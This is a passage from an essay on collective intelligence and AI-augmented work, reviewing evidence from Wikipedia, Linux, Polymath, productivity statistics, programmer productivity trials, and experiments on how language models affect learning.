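Other researchers disputed both the factor and the explanation. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed published data and argued that support for a general factor was weak. They pointed out that a few groups making little effort on any task could produce much of the pattern. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivam Gupta reported three new studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from having more women or from taking turns.

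Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, then pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Their 2021 analysis supported a general factor that predicted performance on other tasks. How a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill. The pooled sample is far larger than any earlier one, which makes it more likely that the factor is real. The factor's cause is less settled, partly because much of the pooled data came from the same research programme.

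Riedl and colleagues measured something different from Collective IQ, even if their findings are all correct. Most of their groups were temporary and had no shared store of knowledge from years of earlier work. A stable difference between such groups shows that some collaborate better than others, but not whether a shared store raises a group's ability. "IQ" is also an awkward name for something meant to grow, because test designers set the average at 100, however able people become. To detect growth, a researcher would have to time the same group on comparable problems over several years, as the flood agencies did with their map.

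### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is probably the closest thing to Engelbart's handbook that the public uses. Thousands of edits go into an article, but the reader sees one current version with links to its sources. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 science articles and found about four inaccuracies per Wikipedia article and three per *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article. Britannica objected to the method, but the comparison showed that unpaid contributors could integrate established knowledge to a respectable standard. The arguments behind an article are less well integrated. They pile up on discussion pages, where a newcomer may reopen a question that editors settled years earlier.

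For several years English Wikipedia grew roughly exponentially. More articles attracted more readers, and some readers became editors, the kind of feedback loop Engelbart wanted. In 2009 Bongwon Suh and colleagues reported that growth had slowed and that other editors were undoing more of the changes made by the most occasional contributors, from about 10 per cent in 2003 to about 25 per cent in 2008. The number of active editors peaked in 2007 at more than 50,000 and fell by about a third over the next several years.

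Wikipedia's own improvements were part of the cause. Editors had written rules and programs that caught vandalism quickly. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that when one of these programs, ClueBot NG, was out of service for periods in 2011, vandalism took nearly twice as long to remove. But they and their colleagues also found that the tools and increasingly rigid rules drove away well-meaning newcomers. In 2018 Nathan TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a similar rise and decline across 740 other wikis, so the pattern is not unique to encyclopedias.

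### Open-source software

Software developers integrate their work more strictly than encyclopedia editors do. A version control system records every change to a program and lets many people work on separate copies. When they combine the copies, the system flags places where two people have changed the same lines, and developers can run automated tests to check whether the combined program still runs. Much else accumulates without being integrated, including old bug reports, abandoned copies and the reasons for a design, which may be buried in years of email.

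The best-known system, Git, began as a case of bootstrapping. Linus Torvalds started writing it in April 2005 to manage development of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system he had created. Within days he was also using Git to manage its own code.

According to the Linux Foundation, the last kernel release before Git contained about 3,600 changes by 389 developers, and a 2016 release contained about 13,400 changes by some 1,600 developers. Each took about ten weeks, and the average fell slightly, from 9.3 changes per developer to 8.4. This is a crude measure, because changes differ in size and the later kernel was larger and harder to alter safely. The developers were already using a commercial version control system before Git.

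Keeping output per person almost steady with four times as many people is still impressive, since larger teams usually lose time to coordination. A shared store seems to have removed a limit on group size. But the project sped up mainly by adding developers, as the chip industry did by adding researchers, and there is no sign in the figures that each developer's gains were compounding.

### The Polymath project

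Wikipedia summarizes what people already know, but in January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed using a blog to find something new, a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem concerns noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. It implies that anyone who fills even a small fixed fraction of the cells must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions.

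Gowers asked participants to post small ideas before working them out fully. After 37 days he announced that they had probably solved the problem. By then 27 people had contributed about 800 mathematical comments, totalling some 170,000 words. Gowers and Michael Nielsen wrote that latecomers found it hard to join, because the comments ran in one long sequence and nobody could easily tell which ideas were still open. The participants integrated the results in a wiki and then in published papers, but a few experts did much of that work.

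Later projects had mixed results. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other. Another Polymath group cut the gap to 4,680 within months and then, building on a new method by James Maynard, to 246. A 2010 Polymath project on Paul Erdős's problem about sequences of +1 and −1 stalled. Five years later Terence Tao solved the problem, using a simplification the group had found and recorded. This is good evidence for keeping a repository, since Tao could build on unfinished work that might otherwise have been lost.

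The projects did not get steadily faster, though their problems varied too much to compare their times fairly. Several later ones petered out. Their organizers had learned how to run an open collaboration, but knowing this did not give them the new ideas they needed to solve hard problems.

### The Carnegie networks

Rulifson complained in 1998 that tools were easy to improve but that the science for improving the human side "just isn't there". The Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, which adopted Engelbart's term "networked improvement community" (NIC) for its education networks, tried to provide some of that science. Its *Why a NIC?* describes combining networks with improvement science, in which people test small changes, measure the results and revise the changes.

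One of its first networks worked on remedial mathematics in American community colleges. Students who did badly on a placement test often had to pass a series of algebra courses before taking one that counted towards a degree, and most never got that far. The network designed Statway, a one-year course that combined remedial work with college-level statistics. Teachers and researchers from about 20 colleges shared data and revised the lessons together.

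In 2011–12, the first year, 51 per cent of about 1,100 students earned college mathematics credit. Among earlier remedial students at the participating colleges, about 6 per cent had done so after one year and 15 per cent after two. The foundation bases its claim of three times the success in half the time on this comparison.

The students who signed up for Statway might have done better even without it. To address this, Hiroyuki Yamada and Anthony Bryk, then the foundation's president, used propensity score matching in a 2016 study. They estimated from student records how likely each student was to enrol in Statway, then compared those who enrolled with similar students who did not. Statway students were still much more likely to earn the credit in one year than their matches were to earn it in two. Matching cannot adjust for what the records omit, such as motivation or an enthusiastic teacher.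 Statway students also earned the credit by passing a different course from the one most of the comparison group took.

A randomized experiment at the City University of New York gives a better idea of what changing the course can do by itself. Alexandra Logue and colleagues, who reported the results in 2016, assigned 907 remedial students to different courses. Of those who went straight into college statistics with a weekly workshop, 56 per cent passed, while 39 per cent of those in ordinary remedial algebra passed that course. Much of Statway's advantage could therefore come from replacing the algebra sequence, which a single college could do without a network.

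Yamada and Bryk did not test the network's contribution separately, which would require giving the same course to two sets of colleges and letting only one set share data and revisions. Statway's success rate stayed at roughly half over the next few years while enrolment grew. Keeping the rate steady in new colleges is harder than achieving it once, but it suggests that the course spread successfully, not that improvement accelerated.

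### What language models do to the stores

Programmers built another large repository at Stack Overflow, a website where they ask questions and vote on the answers. They asked about 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014, but fewer than 4,000 in December 2025, according to the site's public database. The decline began well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many users blamed moderators who closed questions too readily.

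Language models seem to have sped up Stack Overflow's decline. In a 2024 paper, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early model was less useful. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. The average quality of the remaining posts hardly changed, so the lost posts were not just poor ones.

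Wikipedia's losses are much smaller. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen about 8 per cent over the previous few months compared with the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to AI answers in search results and to people looking for information on social media, but it had also just improved how it distinguished people from bots. Liang Lyu and colleagues tied some of the change to chatbots more directly in a 2025 study. They found that, among newer, popular articles, those with text similar to what ChatGPT could produce lost more views and edits after its release.

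These figures support the argument that models weaken the public knowledge stores they learn from. Suppose a programmer finds a bug in a new software library. In 2015 she might have asked about it in public, and the answer would have helped thousands of others. Now she solves it in a private conversation with a model that learned partly from older public answers. The next model may have less public material about the library to learn from. AI companies can also train models on documentation, working code and, where their terms allow, users' conversations, so the models need not get worse. But those conversations would belong to a few companies, and other programmers could not inspect or correct them as they could public answers.

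Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but that each person who accepts a correct answer without understanding it slightly weakens the group's ability to justify what it believes. The argument is philosophical, and the paper includes no measurements.

The opposing argument is that models make the stores easier to use. Engelbart wanted repositories to offer different views for different readers, and software that could search a whole collection for relevant passages. A latecomer to Polymath could now ask a model which ideas among 800 comments were still open. Models can also do some of the integration that Engelbart wanted to assign to logicians. In 2024 Michael Skarlinski and colleagues used a system based on language models to write summaries about human genes from the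 scientific literature. Expert judges who did not know which text was which found fewer unsupported statements in the summaries than in the corresponding Wikipedia articles. Many of those articles were short and had received little attention from editors, so the result is better evidence about neglected parts of Wikipedia than about its best work.

Both effects can occur together, because a reader gains when a model summarizes a repository, but the repository improves only if somebody adds to it or corrects it. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found in 2024 that activity had fallen on Stack Overflow but not in comparable programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go to Reddit for company as well as answers. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies as paying customers for faster access to its data. Their fees can pay for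 servers, but volunteers still have to write and check the articles.

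## Computers, programmers and the productivity paradox

Wikipedia, Linux and the Polymath projects account for a small part of what people do with computers. For decades, most office workers, engineers and scientists have spent much of the day using them. If computers compounded human intellect, these people should have improved at their work faster and faster, and growth in output per hour across the economy should have sped up.

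Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity also counts machinery and other inputs, so it rises only when people get more out of the same resources. A bakery that buys a second oven and bakes more loaves per hour of work raises its labour productivity, but its total factor productivity may stay the same.

### The record

The best-known statement of the puzzle comes from Robert Solow, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1987. In a book review for *The New York Times* earlier that year, he wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Solow, 1987). He observed that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan.

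The table shows approximate growth in output per hour for US businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.2% |

Older estimates in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* show an even steeper fall in productivity growth, from 3.4 per cent a year in 1948–1973 to 1.2 per cent in 1979–1997. In both sets of figures, growth was fast before most firms owned a computer and slowed as they began to buy them. The growth rate doubled in the mid-1990s, then fell back from about 2004, as broadband and later smartphones were spreading.

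The surge left output per hour about 14 per cent higher than nine more years at the old rate would have. A one-off gain looks like this in the statistics, because growth speeds up while people adopt the improvement and slows once they have it. A compounding gain would have kept growth high or pushed it higher.

The newest figures are better but not exceptional. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent between July and September, according to preliminary official data in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, which matches the average annual growth since 1947 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, leaving it about 5 per cent higher than it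 would otherwise be. AI can't account for all of the difference, because the period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, when many low-paid service jobs temporarily disappeared.

### Explaining the paradox

Solow's remark may have exaggerated how common computers were. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviews the usual explanations, starting with the small share of the country's capital and output that computers made up. If computers account for 1 per cent of firms' costs and the amount of computing grows by 20 per cent a year, then by the usual method of growth accounting they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual output growth. This explanation works fairly well for 1987, but computers are now too common for it to explain the slowdown after 2004.

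Statisticians may have missed some of the gains from computers, but this seems to explain at most part of the slowdown in productivity growth. A cash machine that is open at midnight gives bank customers a better service, for example, yet a withdrawal from it may count as the same output as one made after queuing at a branch. Such errors are common, but they could explain a slowdown only if they grew worse around the time it began. In 2016 David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that errors in measuring computers and software had been at least as large before 2004 as after, so correcting them made the slowdown slightly worse. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the slowdown had reduced yearly US output by at least $2.7 trillion by 2015. The largest estimate he could find of the uncounted benefits of the internet and related technology was less than a third of that.

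Paul David argued in 1990 that the productivity gains from computers were merely delayed. He compared computers with electric motors, which supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts, and belts carried the motion to every machine, so owners built multi-storey factories and placed machines along the shafts. Many first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, moved to single-storey buildings and arranged the machines in the order of the work. By 1919 motors supplied about half the power, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

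Engelbart would have recognized this story, because the new artifact achieved little until people changed their methods. David's argument also seemed to predict the surge in productivity growth in the 1990s. In 2000 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of that acceleration to making and using information technology. But the following year the McKinsey Global Institute, a research arm of the consulting firm, found that six industries, including retailing, accounted for nearly all of the acceleration, and that competition and better management often mattered as much as computers. Delay cannot easily explain why growth slowed again after 2004. Defenders of the delay explanation have to say that more gains were still on the way, and unless they say when, continued slow growth cannot prove them wrong.

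In a 1993 article that popularized the phrase "productivity paradox", Erik Brynjolfsson considered measurement, delay and two other possible explanations. One was redistribution, in which computers help one company take business from another without adding to the total. If two airlines buy systems for adjusting their fares and each wins some of the other's passengers, both have spent money without increasing total travel. This would explain why individual firms kept buying computers while national growth stayed low. It fits badly with the surge, because redistribution alone cannot double the growth rate of a whole economy's output per hour.

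The other possibility was poor management. Executives may buy systems that do not help, or let the time saved go to waste. The best evidence comes from comparing companies. In 2012 Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen reported that American-owned firms in Britain got more output from their computers than other foreign-owned firms did. British workplaces also got more from computers after American firms took them over. The researchers linked the difference to how firms hired, promoted and rewarded people. This supports Engelbart's claim that the value of a tool depends on the methods around it. But poor management explains differences between firms better than it explains the timing, because American management did not suddenly decline in 2004.

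### Investment that nobody counts

A later version of the argument about delay estimates the cost of reorganizing. To benefit from a new technology, a company has to retrain people and redesign their work. This is an investment, but accountants usually record it as an ordinary expense, and official statistics mostly leave it out. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson showed in a 2021 paper that measured productivity is therefore too low at first and grows too quickly later. They called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

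Suppose an insurance office of 100 people handles $10 million worth of claims a year. In the second year, ten of them stop handling claims and work out new procedures for a computer system. In the third year, they go back to handling claims, and the new procedures let everyone handle 10 per cent more than in the first year.

| Year | Claims handled | Uncounted investment | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
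|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | none | $10 million | | |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | $11 million | none | $11 million | +22% | +10% |

A statistician who looked only at the second year would think the computers had done harm, while one who looked only at the third would greatly overestimate their benefit.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investment in hardware and software would make US total factor productivity 11.3 per cent higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 points a year. Growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points after the surge, so the J-curve seems to explain about a fifth of the slowdown. The J-curve may matter more for AI, since companies have only begun to reorganize around the technology. But it describes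 a delay in one gain, and the office in the example would need a new idea to get another 10 per cent.

### Programmers as the test case

National productivity figures don't separate programmers from hairdressers and lorry drivers. Engelbart wanted to augment programmers first because their improvement would be easy to judge and would speed up toolmaking. Most programmers have acquired a powerful new tool since 2022, which also makes them a convenient group for economists to study.

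The most careful early experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The researchers then allowed or banned AI for each task at random, with equal odds.

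Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning specialists who had read a description of the experiment predicted a cut of nearly 40 per cent. The programmers' misjudgement matters for Engelbart's approach because he was willing to let an enthusiastic team judge its own progress.

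In screen recordings, people using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, and checking the results, which may account for the extra time. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well, which fits their complaint that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project.

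This result covers tools from the first half of 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are several generations old, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to later models, new projects or unfamiliar code.

From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, recruiting ten of the original programmers and 47 others. This time the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The newcomers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason.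 One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, and they thought it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

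### A company that doubled its output

Experiments with tasks that take a few hours may also miss what people learn over months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking before they are merged into the main program.

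The company reached its target in ten months. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Pull requests did not get smaller, as they would have if programmers had split their work to meet the target, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But programmers chose how heavily to use AI, which may bias the estimate, and other statistical methods gave lower figures, some of them indistinguishable from no effect. Output rose by about 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's code but by only 12 per cent in parts that dated from before 2022, and the smaller gain may be due to chance.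 Becker and colleagues had found their slowdown in old, large projects.

Output rose by about 12 per cent when someone started using AI, then kept rising with use, though the later gains look more like ordinary learning than compounding. In He and colleagues' model, each doubling of the amount of code a person has already written with AI goes with only 2 or 3 per cent more pull requests. A programmer could double her total in the first few weeks, but would later need a year or more to double it again. Better models also arrived during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of those models from that of practice.

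The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI programs did much of the checking instead. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not show whether the code had become harder to maintain.

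Other evidence on the burden of review is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-generated code. Research by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research software, the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-assisted changes.

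### From code to finished software

A pull request is only a step towards something people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub through each stage of production. They matched every programmer who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

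| Stage | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, adds that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, since they can't release software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that more new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

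Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort, and that more code is a poor substitute for the effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code could not replace any human effort at all. If AI multiplies the code by A and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

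[θ·A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3).

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the amount of code rises by 1 per cent. If θ is 0.5, tripling the code raises output by about 24 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. This is closely related to Amdahl's law, with human effort as the fixed step.

Part of the gap probably exists just because AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job, so 17 times as many lines did not mean 17 times as much work. Some of the new projects may also have been experiments that nobody meant to release. And the formula holds human effort fixed, whereas a programmer who spends less time writing code can spend more time testing it. But longer code alone does not easily explain why there were 2.5 times as many pull requests and only 1.3 times as many releases, and He and colleagues saw the same kind of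 queue form inside a company.

A company can shorten the review queue either by helping reviewers understand each change faster (augmentation) or by letting a program approve the change (automation). The company that doubled its output relied mostly on automation. If others do the same, the human steps may stop limiting output even if no one has become better at them.

None of these studies measured whether people used their faster programming to build better programming tools, so none tested the feedback that drew Engelbart to programmers.

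### What the statistics can show

Productivity figures can rule out very large gains. Suppose people spend a third of all working hours on intellectual work with computers, and compounding makes those hours 5 per cent more productive every year. National productivity growth would rise by about 1.7 points, more than doubling the rate of 2007–2019, and economists would have noticed. If only one worker in fifty gained that much, growth would rise by 0.1 points, which is less than an ordinary revision to the figures. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent.

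Slow growth therefore counts against large compounding gains from computers as people have used them. A defender of Engelbart could answer that hardly anyone has used them as he proposed, by adopting new methods and training and using the gains to build better tools. That is a fair point, but it also means that the spread of computers is not evidence for his plan. Another possible reply is that computers did make researchers steadily better, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, the gains still did not produce the acceleration that compounding would require.

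The figures measure output, so we can learn very little from them about understanding. A doctor who learns to understand a rare disease may see the same number of patients per hour as before. An amateur astronomer who learns why stars explode adds nothing to national output. Productivity can also rise without any gain in understanding. If the insurance office replaced half its staff with software and handled as many claims, its output per hour would double, even if nobody left could explain why the software had rejected a claim.

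## Language models as tools for thought

Language models can produce a finished answer to almost any question, so they could leave many more workplaces relying on decisions that nobody there can explain. But they can also present several explanations of a point or respond with a question, so they could serve as tools for thought. Much depends on how companies design them and people use them.

### Outsourcing thought and transforming it

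*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) contrasts two ideas of what computers are for. In the first, which Carter and Nielsen call outsourcing cognition, people give a computer a problem, such as finding the best move in a game of Go, and it returns the solution. In the second, which they call cognitive transformation, a computer offers new representations and operations that people absorb and then think with, as they already do with maps and algebra. Carter and Nielsen consider this the more profound kind of augmentation. Cognitive transformation also matters more for bootstrapping, because people can use the concepts they have absorbed when they design the next tool.

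Carter and Nielsen's examples used models that generate images. When a designer uses one tool to make a typeface bolder, the model thickens the strokes but preserves enclosed spaces such as the hole in an "e". Another tool, by Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues, turns a rough sketch into a realistic shoe, using a model trained on 50,000 pictures. Someone who has only thought of shoes as "size 11, black" can try a higher top, see the result and start to think about features like that. Carter and Nielsen hoped that future models would discover deep principles and display them for people to learn. They admitted that their examples had barely begun to do this, since the rule about enclosed spaces was only implicit in the typeface model. They did not test whether users learned anything.

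A later experiment with a chess program came closer to a test. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported extracting concepts from AlphaZero, which is far stronger than any human player, and finding positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied the program's moves in those positions, and all four then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. Four players are too few to establish much, but they had to choose their moves in the new positions themselves.

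People mostly use language models by typing a question and reading the answer, which is closer to outsourcing. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe an alternative, "process-oriented" support, in which the system helps a person past difficulties so that she can solve the problem herself. She reasons forward to her own solution, whereas someone given a finished solution has to reason backward to check it. They also ask whether what critics call laziness is sometimes a sensible reallocation of effort.

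### Working without the model afterwards

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known school experiment, which involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

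The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with books and notes (the control group), with a plain chat version of GPT-4, or with a guarded version. The guarded version was set up to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with the solutions and common mistakes. Each AI group's score below is the control group's average plus the tool's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
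|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded GPT-4 | 65% | 32% |

Students with plain GPT-4 scored about 50 per cent higher than the control group in practice, then 17 per cent lower in the exam, though they did not think they had done worse. The guarded tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users learned no more than the control group, even though their practice scores had more than doubled.

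GPT-4's mistakes do not seem to explain the students' losses on the exam. Plain GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no clear extra loss on exam problems where it had often reasoned wrongly on the matching practice problem. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that students had used the tutor as a crutch. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that would not solve this problem and may make copying more tempting.

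*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-5, in three experiments with 1,222 adults. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, about half the participants could use GPT-5 for 11 problems, and then everyone did three more without it. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, and the control group 77 per cent. In a reading experiment the figures were 76 and 89 per cent, and the AI group also skipped more questions. But each session lasted only about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Participants also lost access to the AI without warning, so annoyance may explain some of the difference.

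In the same fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this doesn't establish that hints are harmless. Those who said they had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent, far more than the control group, which had no AI. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

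In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had access to a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write all the code. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the assisted group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, while the others averaged 67 per cent. The assisted group was not significantly faster. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the group without AI had met more errors and had to fix them.

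Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the assisted programmers and sorted them into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
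| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The two programmers in the top row started out much like the four who had the assistant write everything, but they followed up with questions and scored more than twice as high. Because the groups were so small and the programmers chose their own approaches, the table is mainly useful for deciding which habits to test next.

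Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported a trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student learned one topic at home with a GPT-4 tutor and another in a class built around group activities. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The tutor took them through problems one step at a time and left the reasoning to them. But *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) points out that the trial tested students right after the lessons, so it could not detect any later loss. Studying alone at their own pace may also have helped the students as much as the AI did.

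*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did include a later test. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without ordinary generative AI. The March version reports that students with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher and that the gain remained a week later. The July version specifies that the sessions were supervised and that students took both tests without help.

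The results may differ because the AI took over different steps. The Turkish students needed to learn to solve problems, and the AI solved the problems for them. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of the topic, and their students used the AI to spend less time writing and more time looking for information. If this explanation is right, the same tool should have the opposite effect on a student who wants to improve her writing.

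There are few longer trials. In 2025 André Barcaui reported that undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5 per cent on a surprise test 45 days later, while those who had studied without it scored 68.5 per cent. Meta-analyses are more favourable. The same year, Ruiqi Deng and colleagues combined 69 experiments and found that ChatGPT improved academic performance by 0.71 standard deviations, though they had concerns about how the studies tested students afterwards. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant differences by subject, length of study or version of the model, none of which separates tools that give answers from tools that give hints.

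*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) offers a reasonable summary of the evidence: controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI can improve people's performance while they have it but leave their later unaided performance unchanged or lower, and that the outcome depends heavily on the design. These experiments do not prove that AI is eroding learning across society. They also don't show whether people who learn one thing faster with AI then learn the next thing faster still, which compounding would require.

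### Evidence about critical thinking

The evidence about critical thinking at work is weaker. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confident people were in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. The survey can't show which caused which, and easy tasks may lead people both to trust the AI and to think less. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) describes studies in which general-purpose chatbots harmed students' critical thinking when nothing in the design guided their use.

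A study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT drew much more attention. They used EEG to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp while 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote correctly from their own essays, compared with two of 18 in each other group. Milos Stankovic and colleagues have questioned the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reporting. Weaker connectivity may also mean only that the ChatGPT users did less of the writing. The failure to quote is more informative, but it shows only poor memory for one essay, not a lasting loss of ability.

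### Designs that build understanding

Several design methods could make a language model leave more behind, and most of them are older than language models.

A tutor can give hints before answers, so that the learner has to supply the missing step. Results with language models are mixed. The guarded tutor in Turkey avoided harm, but it also had the correct solutions, so the hints may not fully explain this result. In Kumar and colleagues' word puzzles, people who received hints did worse afterwards than people who received no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics. Those who could read help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, and those without help by about 2 per cent. That help included worked solutions, so the experiment did not test hints alone.

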